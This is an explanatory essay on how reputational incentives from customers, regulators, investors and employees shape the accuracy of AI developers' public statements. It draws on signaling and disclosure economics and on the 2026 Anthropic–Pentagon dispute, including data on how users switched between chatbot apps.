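# How reputation with customers, regulators, investors and employees shapes what AI developers say in public

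## What is an AI developer's reputation, and who acts on it?

An AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models near the limit of what the technology can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. These companies often speak publicly about what their models can do, what later models will do and how dangerous the models might be. Much of this talk concerns advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The companies call it AGI (artificial general intelligence) or, for systems far beyond people, superintelligence. Outsiders can often check only some of these claims because the developers hold much of the evidence, so how people judge a claim depends a good deal on what they already think of the company.

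Public messaging covers everything a developer tells outsiders. Executives give interviews, write essays and testify to legislatures. Marketing departments buy advertisements. Safety teams publish reports on how they tested a model and what they found. A company that wants to sell shares to the public also files a prospectus, and can be held legally liable for misleading statements in it. Each form has an intended audience, but almost anyone can see almost all of it, so an interview meant for investors also reaches senators and job applicants.

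### Reputation depends on who holds it

Scholars have not settled on a definition of corporate reputation. Olegario and McKenna (2013), in *Introduction*, an essay on how historians treat the subject, call Charles Fombrun's definition perhaps the most widely used. Fombrun defines a reputation as a specific group's collective assessment of how attractive a company is compared with its rivals for resources. A company therefore has a separate reputation with each audience. Each reputation consists of that audience's beliefs about the company's competence, honesty and intentions.

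Surveys from 2026 show how far those sets can diverge. In May, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the yearly ranking of America's 100 most visible brands by the polling firm Harris and the news outlet Axios, according to Axios (2026). Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from 1 point in 2024, while Anthropic's partisan gap was 1 point. Although Anthropic had the higher-ranked brand, its chief executive was slightly less trusted than OpenAI's in a CNBC Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 three months later. More than three in four did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70% for OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

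These results can both be right. The Harris Poll describes its ranking as a record of what ordinary Americans, "aka your consumers", think of a company (*The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings*, 2026). The CNBC survey asked one age group about individuals. Neither was designed to sample the people who sign software contracts or draft AI bills.

Anthropic's reputation with the Trump administration was very low in the same year that it stood high with the general public. The company had refused to lift safeguards that keep its technology out of mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which, Axios writes, infuriated the administration. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, as The Washington Times (2026) recalled in its coverage of the same ranking.

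### Accurate statements and sincere ones

Honesty is part of reputation, and it has two components, either of which can be present without the other. The philosopher Bernard Williams called them Accuracy and Sincerity in his book *Truth and Truthfulness*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Accuracy is the virtue of weighing the evidence carefully before accepting a belief, and Sincerity is the virtue of telling others what one believes. Williams was writing about people, but the distinction also applies to what companies publish. A statement is accurate if it fits the best available evidence and conveys how uncertain that evidence is, and sincere if it fits what the speaker believes.

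A public claim can be sincere but inaccurate, as one from October 2025 very probably was. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, a collection of puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Fortune (2025), Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he did not know about. On his site, "open" meant only that he was unaware of a solution. The Decoder reports that most of the posts then disappeared and that the researchers admitted their mistake. Their retraction proves little about what they believed beforehand, because it came after the error was exposed. But a claim that one well-informed reader could refute at once would have been a strange lie to choose, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, took the episode as a case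 of OpenAI falling for its own hype. Weil could also have made GPT-5 look good by saying accurately that it had found papers Bloom had missed.

Testimony can be accurate without being sincere. Suppose an executive privately thinks that talk of AI catastrophe is nonsense, but tells a legislative committee that experts disagree about the risk and that many of them take it seriously, because the chair plainly wants to hear it.

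Sincerity and accuracy don't guarantee truth. The Notre Dame review describes a villager who shouts that a bear is coming when the shape in the trees is an enemy in a bear suit. The villager is wrong despite being sincere and using the evidence well. Forecasts about advanced AI constantly run this risk. A forecast that fails may still have been accurate in the sense used here, if it fit the evidence available at the time and the forecaster acknowledged the uncertainty.

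### Baum's four audiences

The best-known argument that reputation pushes AI companies toward accuracy comes from Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group that studies threats to civilization. His 2018 paper in the journal *Information*, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, is about stopping false beliefs about superintelligence from spreading. The institute has published a summary under the same title.

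Baum suspects that companies that develop AI are the most likely institutional source of such misinformation, because they gain when people think their technology is safe and good for the world. But he says a company's reputation also affects how interested consumers are in its products, how interested citizens and governments are in regulating it, how much future profit investors expect, and how interested employees are in working there. If those groups wanted accurate messages, the company would have a selfish reason to be accurate. Baum sketches ways to create that incentive, from cultivating public demand to staff protests.

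The claim is best read as a hypothesis. The paper makes it in a few sentences and gives no data on AI companies. According to the institute's own summary, research on misinformation offered little on prevention, so the paper "had to be a bit more creative".

Others have since restated parts of it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, wrote that a better reputation for safe development will "probably" help a company attract talent and customers. They treated regulation as a separate incentive and did not give investors their own heading. Their report also suggests that safety methods too immature for current products do less for a company's reputation, however much they might matter later. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, by contrast, protects the company's reputation today by making offensive replies less likely.

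The four audiences differ in what they control and in how quickly they can use it.

Customers decide whether to buy, renew or switch. Someone with a monthly subscription can cancel in minutes, but a business that has built software on a developer's models may need months to move, and may have to wait for a contract to end first.

Governments decide what a developer must do before and after it releases a model, but laws and lawsuits are slow. Baum gives the example of the American case against the tobacco company Philip Morris and others for deceiving the public about cancer. The case began in 1999, after decades of deception, and produced a first ruling in 2006 that survived appeal in 2009. The order against Anthropic was much faster. It needed no new law, because the government is a customer as well as a regulator and can stop buying.

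Investors decide how much capital a developer gets and on what terms. Shareholders in a listed company such as Meta can sell within seconds of a statement they dislike. Investors in a private developer have the most influence when it next raises money, which may be many months away, and until then they can do little except put pressure on the board.

Employees and recruits act on a developer's reputation when they decide whether to work there. A recruit can turn down an offer the same day, and an engineer can resign within weeks. Employees who want to change what the company does have to organize, as Google's staff did in 2018 when they campaigned successfully against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project.

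Even the slower of these reactions may come too early for the claims that matter most. When a developer says what AI will be like in the next decade, buyers, shareholders and recruits act on the statement years before anyone can know whether it was right.

### Greenwashing and brownwashing

Baum borrowed two terms from research on environmental claims. A company greenwashes when it claims more virtue than it has, to please an audience that values it. His example is a fossil fuel company that publicizes the emissions saved by solar panels on its headquarters and plays down how its main business increases emissions. A company brownwashes when it keeps quiet about its good conduct because customers dislike such conduct or investors fear that it reduces profit.

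Brownwashing shows up in data on American electric utilities. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014), the study from which Baum took the two terms, compared the greenhouse gas cuts that 54 utilities reported to a voluntary government registry with their actual cuts between 1995 and 2003. Kim and Lyon worked out the actual cuts mainly from fuel records that company officers had to certify as true. For each company and year, they subtracted the actual cut from the reported one and divided the result by the reported cut. A utility that reported a cut of 100 tons and achieved 80 scores 0.2, which is greenwashing. One that reported 100 and achieved 130 scores −0.3, which is brownwashing. Scores clustered around zero, so plenty of companies reported more or less honestly, but many overstated their cuts and many others understated them.

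Whether utilities overstated or understated depended on which audience mattered most at the time. As Lyon puts it in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely." Growing utilities, which needed permits from regulators, tended to overstate. Utilities in states that had deregulated electricity answered more directly to shareholders and tended to understate, especially when profits were low. They had some reason to, since earlier studies that Kim and Lyon cite found that share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary emissions cuts.

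Scrutiny from outsiders reduced both distortions. In a state with an average density of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, growth increased overstatement by only a little over a third as much as it would have in a state with no members. The effect on brownwashing was weaker. Accident alone would not explain why the errors were correlated with growth and profit, though some honest companies no doubt missed the true figure because the registry's rules were loose (companies could choose their own baselines, for instance).

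An AI developer would be greenwashing if it built an advertising campaign around a safety project but left out how small a share of its budget the project gets. It would be brownwashing if it spent months testing a model for dangerous behavior but kept this out of its sales material, for fear that buyers would expect an overly cautious model or investors would expect a delay. The US government's treatment of Anthropic gives developers with similar safeguards another reason to mention them less.

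Baum saw some benefit in greenwashing, even though it lets companies escape blame they deserve. People may still learn from an oil company's flattering advertisement that humans are warming the planet, and they may learn something true about superintelligence from an AI developer's.

### Misleading people about the technology itself

Greenwashing and brownwashing concern a company's conduct. A developer can also mislead people about the technology by overstating or understating what it can do or how dangerous it is. Each of these misstatements might please some audience. The examples below are invented.

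| Misleading claim | What it might sound like | Who might welcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability overstated | "Our model replaces a senior engineer," when it does so on a few kinds of task | Investors betting on future profits; customers looking for a reason to buy; recruits who want to work at the frontier |
| Capability understated | "It is only a tool for drafting text," of a model that can run long projects alone | Officials who would rather not regulate; customers whose staff fear for their jobs |
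| Danger overstated | "The next version could end civilization," with no evidence to support it | Recruits who want to work on safety; officials seeking grounds for new rules; investors who hear danger as power |
| Danger understated | "We have solved safety," when tests keep finding failures | Customers worried about liability; investors worried about delay; governments that want growth |

The last column is conjecture, and people within each group will disagree. Officials, for example, differ on whether they want grounds to regulate. Baum uses the term "politicized skepticism" for doubt about advanced AI that someone voices to avoid regulation rather than to understand the subject.

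Claims about capability and danger are also hard to separate, because a model must be very capable to do great harm. A developer that wants to sound powerful to investors and harmless to regulators has to support both claims with the same facts. The computer scientist Peter Bentley complained in 2018 that large claims about AI bring in both big investment and new regulation. Predictions about jobs seem to have had a similarly mixed effect. A prediction that AI will soon do most office work may please shareholders, but office workers hear it too. Axios lists executives' own forecasts of disruption among the causes of public unease, though this is its interpretation, as the figures it gives do not isolate the effect of those forecasts. In those figures, 42% of Gen Z respondents expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials, who are more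 settled in their careers.

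## When does concern for reputation make public statements more accurate?

In the 1980s, economists worked out much of the theory of when a self-interested speaker tells the truth. Their examples included salesmen, job applicants and boxes of apples, but their reasoning also applies to an AI developer that wants investors to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are harmless. Such a developer may distort the truth somewhat because it cares what people think of it. Whether it does depends largely on whether its audiences can check what it says, and on what they would do if they caught it lying.

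### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check or enforce. "Our future models will be safe" is an example, but "This model scored 80% on a public test" is not, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test.

Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an applicant, Sally, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy one. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and miserable in the demanding job when it is low, she will describe her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and a sensible employer will ignore her.

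Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a speaker who knows more than the listener and has partly conflicting interests. It shows that the speaker will reveal only a range within which the truth lies, and that talk can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose a model's danger is scored from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely beforehand, and only the developer knows the true one. The developer would like regulators to believe a score 10 points too low, but not much lower, because badly unprepared regulators might let an accident happen that ruins the industry. If regulators took exact scores at face value, a developer with an 80 would report 70. Regulators would learn to add 10, the developer would start reporting 60, and before long regulators could learn nothing from the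 reported scores.

A vaguer report avoids this. Suppose the developer can say only "below 70" or "above 70", and regulators assume the midpoint of the range they hear, 35 or 85. A developer with an 80 wants them to believe 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully says "above 70". A developer with a 50 wants them to believe 40, so it truthfully says "below 70". With a bias of 10 points, no report with more than two ranges would be credible. With a bias of 5 points, the developer could credibly use three ranges, and with a bias of 25 or more, regulators could learn nothing from what it says.

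A vague warning such as "the risk is serious" may be evasive, or it may be the most a developer can credibly say. Farrell and Rabin point out that a listener can always rationally ignore cheap talk, but that people usually don't. They start from the ordinary meaning of the words and ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also seem to lie less than game theory predicts, but that finding is about individuals, and a corporate communications department may be more willing to lie.

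### One statement, two audiences

Developers can seldom address one audience at a time. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a speaker who knows which of two things is true and two listeners who don't. Each listener acts on what she believes, and the speaker cares about both actions. In private, he will be honest with a listener if, whichever thing is true, he is better off when she knows it. In public, he has to tell both listeners the same thing, so he will be honest if, whichever thing is true, his gains from their knowing it outweigh his losses across the two of them.

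Suppose a developer knows whether its next model is powerful or modest. The invented figures below show, in millions of dollars, how much better or worse off the developer is when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

| What the model is really like | Investors believe the truth | Regulators believe the truth | Both believe the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | +50 | −30 | +20 |
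| Modest | −20 | +40 | +20 |

A developer with a modest model would call it powerful when speaking privately to investors, because the truth would cost it 20 million dollars. Investors should therefore ignore that claim. A developer with a powerful model would likewise call it modest when speaking privately to regulators, who should ignore that claim too. In public, the developer is 20 million dollars better off telling the truth than lying, whichever model it has, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline and suggest that it might arise for a company that wants a high bond rating from one audience and low wage demands from another.

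But two audiences with opposite wishes make a developer's statements more accurate only if the stakes also vary with the truth. In the table, investors' confidence is worth more when the model is powerful, perhaps because the company can put the money to good use. Avoiding regulation is worth more when the model is modest, perhaps because a modest model earns too little to pay for compliance. If investors' confidence were always worth 50 million and regulators' alarm always cost 30 million, the developer would call every model powerful and nobody would learn anything from the claim. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a real developer's stakes vary with the truth.

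Adding a second audience can also make a developer less honest. Suppose a developer would tell regulators about a security weakness in private because it wants the government's help in fixing it. If investors are also listening, it may have more to lose from frightening them than to gain from the help, in which case it will play the weakness down. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. In one-sided discipline, the help is worth more to the developer than the investors' confidence, so it tells the truth in public and investors learn something they would not have learned had it spoken only to them. In the two remaining cases, the speaker is either honest with everyone in every setting or credible in none.

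Confidential briefings therefore have a respectable purpose, but regulators have reason to distrust them when the developer would gain by misleading regulators alone.

The developer in the table might prefer to say nothing. Suppose that if it did, investors would put their money in and regulators would leave the company alone. With a powerful model, the developer would gain the 50 million from investors and avoid the 30 million loss. With a modest one, it would gain the 40 million from regulators and avoid the 20 million loss. Silence pays better than the truth in both cases, even though the truth would be believable. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion who hides his intentions so that neither of them leaves. They expected a speaker in this position to avoid public statements but still be willing to talk in private, where his words would mean nothing.

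Laboratory evidence gives this kind of model some support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games with one sender and several receivers. Senders passed on more information in games where the theory allowed honest talk than in those where it did not, and adding an audience changed what they communicated.

### Good news that anyone can check

Farrell and Gibbons assumed that listeners cannot verify what they are told. Incentives change a great deal when listeners can. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a box. He can say nothing or say "at least 50", but he cannot lie, because the buyer will open the box and hold him to his claim.

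A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so. Buyers can then work out that an unlabeled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will say so too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until only the seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from speaking. Buyers therefore assume the worst of a silent seller, and every seller with something better to report does so. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about his product and can hide any of them but falsify none.

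The result doesn't depend on reputation, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. Customers can check some claims about AI, as Grossman's buyer can check the apples, so the same reasoning applies to those claims. If a developer's model does well on a safety test that customers can repeat, the developer will want to publish the score, and customers may wonder whether rivals that publish nothing did worse.

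A claim about catastrophic risk is much harder to check. If no catastrophe happens, that doesn't disprove a forecast of either 10% or 1%. Grossman makes a similar point about a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and suggests warranties for such cases. A buyer who cannot judge how well a car was built can still see whether it breaks down, and a manufacturer that promises to pay for breakdowns has good reason to build well or charge enough to cover them. A developer could likewise promise to compensate a customer whose data its model leaks. Such a promise would not work for a global catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no survivors to compensate.

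The apple argument also works only if everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Every buyer prefers more apples, so they all suspect that an unlabeled box holds few. When a developer is silent about its next model, an investor might suspect that the model is weak while a regulator suspects that it is dangerous. The developer cannot reassure both with the same disclosure.

Grossman warns that his result fails when disclosure is costly, as it sometimes is for AI developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on published evidence that they had kept their promises. The study acknowledges that a company might keep a promise without publishing evidence, in some cases for security reasons. A company that explained in detail how it protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might help someone steal them.

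Buyers must also know that the seller has something to hide. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studied annual reports, points out that a company with little to say about AI risk may have failed to recognize the risk, chosen not to discuss it, or not yet used AI in ways that matter much. Asking the company directly doesn't help if the buyer doesn't know what to ask about, as in Grossman's example of a house with countless possible defects.

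Even honest answers can mislead if they are incomplete. Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also found that when a buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman may report the most favorable ones and leave out the rest. AI developers seem to do something similar. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities, and observed that capability results help companies market their products. No company in the index disclosed its safety measures in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

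Milgrom's buyer knows that the missing facts are probably worse, but real people are often less suspicious. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A customer who buys a laptop every few years gets some feedback of this kind, but nobody gets repeated feedback on whether developers were right about human extinction.

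If silence about AI risks looked bad, most large companies would presumably have acknowledged some by now. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgment of 24 AI risks. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its makers did not intend. These figures are an imperfect test of the apple argument, because admitting to a risk is not plainly good news in the way a full box is. The sample also left out several leading developers because they were not publicly listed. Still, companies don't seem to think silence about misalignment harms them much.

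The law could penalize silence more heavily, but this can have unexpected side effects. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) uses a model of a company and its investors to show that the risk of lawsuits for hiding bad news can lead the company to publish less good news.

### Statements that are expensive to fake

A company that cannot prove its good intentions can spend money to show them. This is a costly signal, an act or statement that people believe because an insincere company would find it too expensive. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who argued that able workers might get an education mainly because less able workers would find it too costly to do the same.

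The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in 2023. Under its broader definition, a signal is costly if the sender would suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss by backing down. CSET describes four ways to create such signals, which differ mainly in when the sender bears the loss.

A developer ties its hands when it publicly promises to test every model before release, because breaking the promise would embarrass it. It incurs sunk costs when it spends money it cannot recover on testing facilities. It takes on installment costs when it agrees to let outsiders verify its systems year after year. It takes on reducible costs when it spends money at the start that it may later recover, for instance by investing in models whose workings people can interpret, which customers may turn out to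 like. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the same four categories to analyze how a state might convince a rival that it would not abuse powerful AI.

A promise to test models is the easiest of these to fake, since a company can always run an undemanding test. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show, and how a signal's meaning shifts as companies respond to perverse incentives. For example, publishing a safety policy may have distinguished a developer when few had one, but stops doing so once they all do.

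Anthropic's refusal to lift its safeguards was a costly signal because the company lost its federal business over it. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence about its other statements, including its forecasts of what advanced AI will do.

### What a false estimate would cost

Reputation can also make it costly to lie in ordinary statements. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argued that sellers can have a selfish reason to deliver the quality they promise. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarizes their model as one in which future prices are high enough above cost that a seller would rather keep its future profits than cheat today. The same reasoning applies to honesty if customers care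 about it and have some chance of discovering a lie. Most corporate statements therefore fall between the two extremes economists first studied, in which lying is either free or impossible. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models the cases in between.

A hypothetical company privately puts the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe at 10% and is considering telling the public that it is 1%. The lower figure would reassure customers and bring in an extra $200 million in sales. If someone exposed the lie, perhaps by leaking an internal memo, the company would lose $1 billion in business.

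Call the chance of exposure *p*. Saying 1% brings an expected profit, in millions, of

200 − 1,000*p*

compared with saying 10%. Candor pays only if this is negative, which happens when *p* is greater than 200/1,000, or 20%. A company that sees a one in ten chance of exposure would expect to come out 100 million dollars ahead by understating the risk.

Suppose the company's rivals are candid about the risk. Customers who have heard 10% from everyone else may not find one company's estimate of 1% very reassuring, so assume the gain from giving that estimate falls to 50 million dollars. The threshold drops to 50/1,000, or 5%, and with a one in ten chance of exposure the company does better to tell the truth.

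The timing of a leak matters as well as its probability. The company gets the sales this year, but the leak might come five years later, after the executives who made the statement have left. If the company gives the later loss only half its weight, the threshold probability when rivals stay silent rises from 20% to 40%. A start-up that expects to run out of money next year will give the loss almost no weight.

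Fear of exposure gives the company a reason to be sincere, but it improves accuracy only if the company has studied the question properly. A leaked memo can show that the company believed the risk was 10%, but not whether 10% was a sensible estimate. If the company had sincerely but carelessly concluded that the risk was 1%, it could say so without fear of this kind of exposure, and a better-informed critic could at most dispute the figure. The company could even make itself safer by never asking its staff for an estimate, because there would be no memo to leak.

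### The first company to speak candidly

The gap between the two thresholds is a penalty for going first. In an online debate during the GPT-4 era about whether developers should openly state their views on the risk, one participant imagined OpenAI announcing a 10% chance that its AGI would kill over a billion people while Meta continued to dismiss such fears. He guessed that OpenAI would lose a lot of business, because corporate customers would not want to be publicly linked to a supplier that thought it might end the world, especially if they could buy a similar product from a company that made no such statement. In the worst case, he thought, regulators would also treat OpenAI harshly and leave Meta alone.

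Another participant doubted that the effect was so strong. Dario Amodei had already put the chance of a civilization-ending outcome at around 25%, and Meta's Yann LeCun was dismissive of the danger, yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seemed to have lost much as a result. The participant asked why an obscure page on a company's website would do more damage than its chief executive's interviews, and whether any company had ever been regulated more strictly than its rivals because it had called for regulation of its industry.

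The reply is a good answer to the claim that candor would be ruinous, but it is weaker evidence that candor is harmless, because both companies were growing so fast that nobody would have noticed some lost sales. A customer can also dismiss an interview as one man's opinion more easily than an official company estimate, which might end up in a procurement review or an insurer's questionnaire. Both sides are guessing at how much candor would hurt a company.

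The worked example suggests that its size may matter less than what the other companies do. These are the expected gains from saying 1% instead of 10%, in millions of dollars:

| Chance of exposure | If rivals also understate the risk | If rivals are candid |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +170 | +20 |
| 10% | +100 | −50 |
| 30% | −100 | −250 |

Every company understates the risk at 3% and tells the truth at 30%. At 10%, each company wants to do whatever the others are doing, so an industry could stay candid or stay misleading for years, with its companies no more virtuous in one case than in the other. Companies could avoid this problem by publishing together, though the participants in the debate wondered whether antitrust law would allow it.

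This assumes that a company gains less from reassuring customers when its rivals are candid than when they are reassuring too. The opposite is at least as easy to imagine. If nervous customers all moved to the one supplier that told them not to worry, the gain from saying 1% might rise to 400 million dollars when rivals were candid, and the threshold would be 40% instead of 5%. Each candid company would then give the next one more reason to reassure customers instead. Which of these happens depends on whether customers believe a company that contradicts all its rivals, and that probably depends on its reputation.

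### Keeping quiet about good work

Fear for its reputation can also stop a company from saying true things that reflect well on it. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had led their employers to spend more on responsible AI. The term here mostly meant fairness, ethics and avoiding bias. All 16 cited fear of bad press as a major motive. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures when trying to persuade their managers.

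But one participant, who worked for a social media company, reported that the company was doing responsible-AI work and was too scared to talk about it. The company also avoided any measures that would make the work visible, because journalists might find fault with it. As a result, outsiders could not distinguish the company from one that had done nothing.

Another participant described a fear of lawsuits, including ones with little legal merit. Even a weak case might reach discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and something embarrassing might come out. Good press did not seem to motivate companies much. The only notable exception was an organization that had won a public ethics award and wanted to live up to it.

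The social media company was also brownwashing, but it feared that critics would find its good conduct inadequate, whereas the electric utilities feared that shareholders would dislike theirs. Harbaugh and To (2005) describe another reason to withhold good news. The people who gain the most from announcing it are often those who only just qualify for it, so the announcement can make the speaker look worse. The paper's example is an academic deciding whether to call himself "Professor" in his voicemail greeting. Similarly, a developer that boasts of passing an easy safety test may leave people wondering whether it has passed any hard ones. Harbaugh and To found that it can help if a third party announces the news or if the speaker has to disclose it.

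The account of the social media company's silence comes from one employee in 2023, and the interviews did not focus on frontier AI companies or catastrophic risk. Criticism of a fairness project is also a milder threat than losing customers who think their supplier might end the world. If a company kept quiet to avoid such criticism, some would plausibly keep quiet to avoid losing those customers.

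## Do customers respond to what AI developers say?

A developer that keeps quiet for fear of losing customers assumes that customers would notice what it said and act on it. The closest thing to a test of that assumption came in February and March 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions in a dispute with the Pentagon and users could easily switch between their chatbots.

### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal

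Before the dispute, the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on its classified networks under a deal worth up to $200 million. Hegseth wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". He warned Amodei that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would end the contract and label the company a national security risk, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

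Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses that Anthropic's contracts had never covered: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets with no person involved. He objected to surveillance mostly on grounds of values and law. He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could turn those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to the weapons on technical grounds, writing that today's most advanced systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, though he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defense.

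DW reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides still disagreed about who would set the limits and how to word them, and a last round of drafting failed to resolve this. In Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson complained that the supposed compromise came with legalese that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

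On Friday, February 27, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Altman, who had supported Anthropic's stand, announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement for classified work.

OpenAI published its terms the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. Its models would run only in the cloud, it would operate its own safety filters, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. But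 the contract let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, wording Anthropic had rejected, and it barred autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The published clauses did not mention personal data that the government buys, which was the gap in the law that Amodei had described two days earlier.

On March 2, OpenAI amended the agreement to bar intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services under this contract. Altman wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had been trying to calm things down but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* that the original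 wording had left legitimate questions unanswered. Outsiders disagreed about whether the new wording answered them, and The Intercept (2026) argued that a week of muddled messaging had only raised more questions.

Anthropic sued the Pentagon on March 9, and Microsoft backed the suit, as The Information (2026) reported. A federal judge later blocked the ban.

### What users did that week

US users uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. That 295% rise compares with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% the same Saturday. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days, and Claude reached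 the top of Apple's US app chart. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose, by 28% and then 25%.

Percentages this large can describe a small number of people. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 normally deletes the app on a given day (an invented figure), a 295% rise means about four in 1,000 do. Lee doesn't say how many people uninstalled the app, but she reports that ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily US users than the previous week. Visits to its US website were down 17%, though some of that may come from comparing a Sunday with a working week.

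On Monday, March 2, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose 3%. Claude's rose 10%, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so on these figures ChatGPT gained something like 18 users that day for every one that Claude gained. (Mondays are probably busy for both.)

Estimates differ even on the direction of some changes. Lee reports that ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 5% on March 1, whereas Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites estimates from another firm, Similarweb, that they rose by almost 4%.

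### Whether the shift lasted

The boycott lasted beyond the weekend. In *State of AI 2026*, also for Sensor Tower, Huang (2026) found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at roughly 200% above the app's average in the week of March 9 to 15. That was a week after OpenAI had amended the contract, so the clearer wording evidently didn't end the protest at once. Claude led ChatGPT in downloads only from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT led every day after that up to Huang's report in June, though by much less than before March.

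Apptopia, a rival firm, publishes *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief on how daily US users of the leading chatbot apps split among those apps. The figures below combine several issues.

| Share of US daily users, 2026 | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |

Claude's share more than doubled in March, when its downloads nearly tripled to 7.4 million, and the dispute very probably caused much of that growth. ChatGPT's loss is harder to attribute to the dispute. Its share fell by about three points between January and February, before the Pentagon deal could have had any effect, and by about three more between February and March. Apptopia put ChatGPT's share at 57% the previous August, and Google's Gemini gained most of the share ChatGPT lost over those months. ChatGPT's US downloads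 even rose 8% in March.

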